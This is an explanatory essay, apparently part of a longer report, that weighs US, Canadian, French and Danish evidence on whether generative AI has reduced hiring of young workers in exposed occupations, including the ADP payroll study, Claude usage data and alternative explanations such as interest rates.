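Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. The 19% figure in most headlines is the gap between these two sets. If each had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed set would have ended with 890 and the other with 1,100, and 890 is 19% less than 1,100.

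Only about half of the gap comes from a fall in exposed jobs, and the rest comes from growth in other jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse because no one is hiring junior programmers also widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in others. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%, so the change in these occupations was more a shift toward older workers than a loss of jobs.

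The gap has widened from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm, so the three headline numbers can't be read as a trend.

The firms reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell for young workers in both exposed and less exposed jobs. Layoff announcements can therefore miss the effects of AI, because an employer can stop replacing juniors who leave without announcing anything.

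Base pay hardly changed. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, and starting pay for young hires had no clear link to exposure. The O-ring model predicts rising pay for people who keep the last tasks, and Autor and Thompson's theory predicts higher pay and fewer jobs when automation removes the simpler tasks. The payroll data show fewer jobs for young workers but not higher pay. However, the data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs, and wages are usually slow to adjust.

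### Whether AI took the juniors' tasks

One explanation that closely fits the 90% claim is that AI does the routine, easily checked part of a job and leaves the part that needs judgement, so employers want people who already have that judgement. Juniors used to justify their wages by doing the routine part while they learned the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces *codified* knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than *tacit* knowledge, which they pick up through practice.

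One test of the idea used data on how people in each occupation use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into those where the user hands over a task and those where the user works on it with Claude's help. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose share of handed-over work was one standard deviation above the average. The difference was about 4 points for people in their late twenties and close to zero for older workers. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people used Claude more as a helper.

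Juniors have fared worse in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. But the Claude usage data begin in early 2025, two years after junior employment began to fall behind. Some firms may have started giving Claude the work because they no longer had juniors to do it.

State-level data support the same conclusion. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, relative to the size of the labour force, and fell least in the states that use it least. States with many Claude users may also have more technology companies, so this comparison alone can't show that AI use caused the larger fall.

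Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that adopted AI with other firms, using résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell relative to other firms. This is early for AI to be the cause, because ChatGPT was a few months old and few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then. Firms that advertise for AI specialists probably also differ from other firms in ways that affect whom they hire.

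The trials of AI assistants described earlier would suggest the opposite pattern, because newcomers to customer support gained most, which should make them more attractive to employers. The two findings are compatible if an assistant makes juniors better at tasks the firm still needs people to do, while an agent that does those tasks by itself removes the reason to hire them.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

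The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing costs more, firms cut hiring, and a hiring freeze hurts people who don't yet have a job. Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, consider the Stanford diagnosis flawed and suggest interest rates as an alternative explanation. Google sells AI, so it has some interest in the answer, but whether the argument is right depends on the data.

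Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and were correcting the excess. The spread of remote work could also be a factor, since beginners are harder to train at a distance, and so could the harm that school and university closures did to recent graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group, at firms that ADP had served since 2018.

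| Factor allowed for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | Very unlikely |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Very unlikely |
| Remote work | 15.2 | Very unlikely |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | Borderline |
| All three together | 8.0 | Yes |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it may understate how hard higher rates hit software or consulting firms. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

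Over-hiring explains part of the fall. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points from 2018–19 to mid-2020, then fell about 30. By November 2022 the fall had undone the pandemic rise, but it continued for another 17 points, which a simple correction for over-hiring would not explain. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changed the result very little. Indeed Hiring Lab found a similar sequence in Canada, where the share of people in their twenties who held well-paid, highly exposed jobs rose sharply, then slipped after 2022.

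Allowing for education halves the gap, and this adjustment is the hardest to interpret. If graduates have done badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted studies, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Employment of young workers fell in exposed jobs that need no degree too, while it grew in less exposed ones, so worse education can't explain the whole gap.

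Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires.

ADP's clients may not be representative of the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where the census survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better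 than others. Part of that difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses.

The 19% figure therefore doesn't apply to the whole economy. For young people seeking office jobs in private firms, a large relative decline seems well established, and AI probably explains some of it. AI's share could be anywhere from well under half to most of the decline, and the tests so far can't narrow that range much.

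### Unemployment among exposed workers

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported in a July 2026 essay that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. According to Lichtenberg, the American unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was close to its highest in decades. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

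Lichtenberg reads this as evidence against Amodei's warnings, and it does count against an early crash. But Amodei gave a range of one to five years from May 2025, so most of that period remains. McCrory himself acknowledged that AI could be much more disruptive if it begins to automate innovation.

His finding is also compatible with the Stanford one, and he notes that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs has softened. American labour statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has applied for programming jobs but never held one isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. If AI mainly keeps new people from entering an occupation, that occupation's unemployment rate may not change at all. Graduates who give up and take other work aren't counted as unemployed either.

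Bank of Canada economists used Canada's monthly Labour Force Survey to separate the flows that make up unemployment. They estimated how a worker in a job fully exposed to AI would differ from one in a job with no exposure.

| Gap between full and zero exposure (percentage points) | 2015–19 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of being unemployed | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Chance that an unemployed person finds a job | −2.2 | −13.9 |
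| Chance that an employed person becomes unemployed | 0.0 | 0.1 |

People in exposed jobs were no more likely to lose them than before, but those without work had much more trouble finding it. The figures overstate the gap between real workers, because nobody's exposure is at either extreme. The chance of finding work would differ by about 4 percentage points in 2025 between a job with an exposure of 0.5 and one with 0.2, up from less than 1.

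The comparison period ended before the pandemic, so the change since then also reflects a surge in immigration and the disruption of world trade. The Bank of Canada chose an exposure index that accounts for ethical and legal limits and therefore ranks judges and teachers among the least exposed workers. Other indexes would rank them much higher, so studies that seem to disagree about "exposed occupations" may be describing different jobs.

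### Weak hiring beyond the exposed jobs

Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's AI exposure. Growth was weaker for 15- to 29-year-olds than for people aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. It was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, though graduates tend to hold the more exposed jobs. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that Canadian businesses had been hiring less regardless of AI exposure, with a large fall in jobs that involve a lot of coding. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

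*The Weakest Link*, a paper from the Ottawa research centre CSLS, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and the rest to people losing or leaving jobs. That resembles the American pattern for jobs exposed to AI. But the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026, and few teenagers apply for the office jobs where AI does the most work. An ordinary slowdown can therefore also bring fewer hires and few layoffs, so only the difference between more and less exposed jobs can point to AI.

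The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes how AI could replace workers whose tasks it automates, but could also raise demand for workers by making them more productive. Researchers can't yet determine the net effect on jobs because firms still make limited use of AI and too little time has passed. The first redundancies that employers attributed to AI were mainly in finance and IT.

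Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, conducted between February and April 2026. About two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and 31% of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains. Over the following three years, firms expected larger gains, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices.

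The last expectation weakens the hopeful account, which relies mainly on lower prices to bring in more customers. Expectations can be wrong, though, and a competitor may force prices down. Another survey, covering the euro area, had the opposite result on jobs. Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This may be because growing firms invest more in everything, including AI.

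The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard comes closest to observing the effect on individuals. Using a chatbot had no detectable effect on a person's pay or recorded hours. The pay result is unsurprising, because time savings averaged about 3%, and pay would have risen by only about that much even if employers had passed on the whole gain. Danish unions and employers also negotiate much of the country's pay collectively, which slows any change. The comparison covers only people who have jobs, so it can't detect beginners whom firms decided not to hire.

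### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because AI can take over whole conversations there. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, employment of young customer-service staff in the ADP records has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older staff has stayed fairly stable or grown.

Companies also move call-centre work abroad to save money, which lowers employment in rich countries even without AI. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that call-centre jobs in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the growth is weak evidence of what AI has done since.

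The number of call-centre workers could stay stable either because chatbots answer few calls or because they answer many while customers get in touch more often. Researchers could tell which from the number of calls that people and machines each handled, but not from headcount alone.

### What a steady headcount can hide

The same problem affects every occupation that has kept its size. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people both before and after AI arrives. The table gives three ways this could happen. In the first and third, AI does 90% of the work wherever firms adopt it, and checking that work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, so each worker at those firms becomes 5.3 times as fast.

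| What happened | People employed | Work done (100 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm automates 90%, and customers buy 5.3 times as much | 100 | about 530 |
| AI saves each worker 3% of the time, and demand grows 3% | 100 | about 103 |
| Firms with 5 of the workers automate 90% and keep one person, while the others hire 4 more | 100 | about 104 |

The first row is Amodei's expanding 10%, reduced by the effort of checking. The second is slow adoption, and the third is severe displacement at a few firms, hidden by growth elsewhere. Employment figures alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Data on output and prices would identify the first, because a fivefold rise in the amount of legal or accounting work would be hard to miss. Distinguishing the second from the third requires records from individual firms. None of the employment studies measures output per worker. In surveys of time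 use, workers saved only a few percent of their hours on average, so slow adoption is the most likely description of most occupations so far.

Headcount also changes slowly when firms adjust by hiring less. If people stay in an occupation for 40 years, each year's intake is 2.5% of the workforce. Cutting the intake by a fifth shrinks the occupation by only 0.5% a year, or 5% after ten years, and a modest rise in demand for experienced staff could offset even that. After those ten years, the occupation would have a fifth fewer people with up to ten years' experience, the group it would later need as senior reviewers.

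Job titles also hide changes in what workers do. A programmer who used to write code and now mostly reviews it has the same title in payroll data, as does a translator who now corrects machine translations.

The ADP records stop in June 2026 and McCrory's analysis dates from July, but the best agents' score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since mid-2026. Employers usually take months or years to reorganise around a new tool, so the available employment data mostly reflect what firms did with the assistants of 2024 and 2025.
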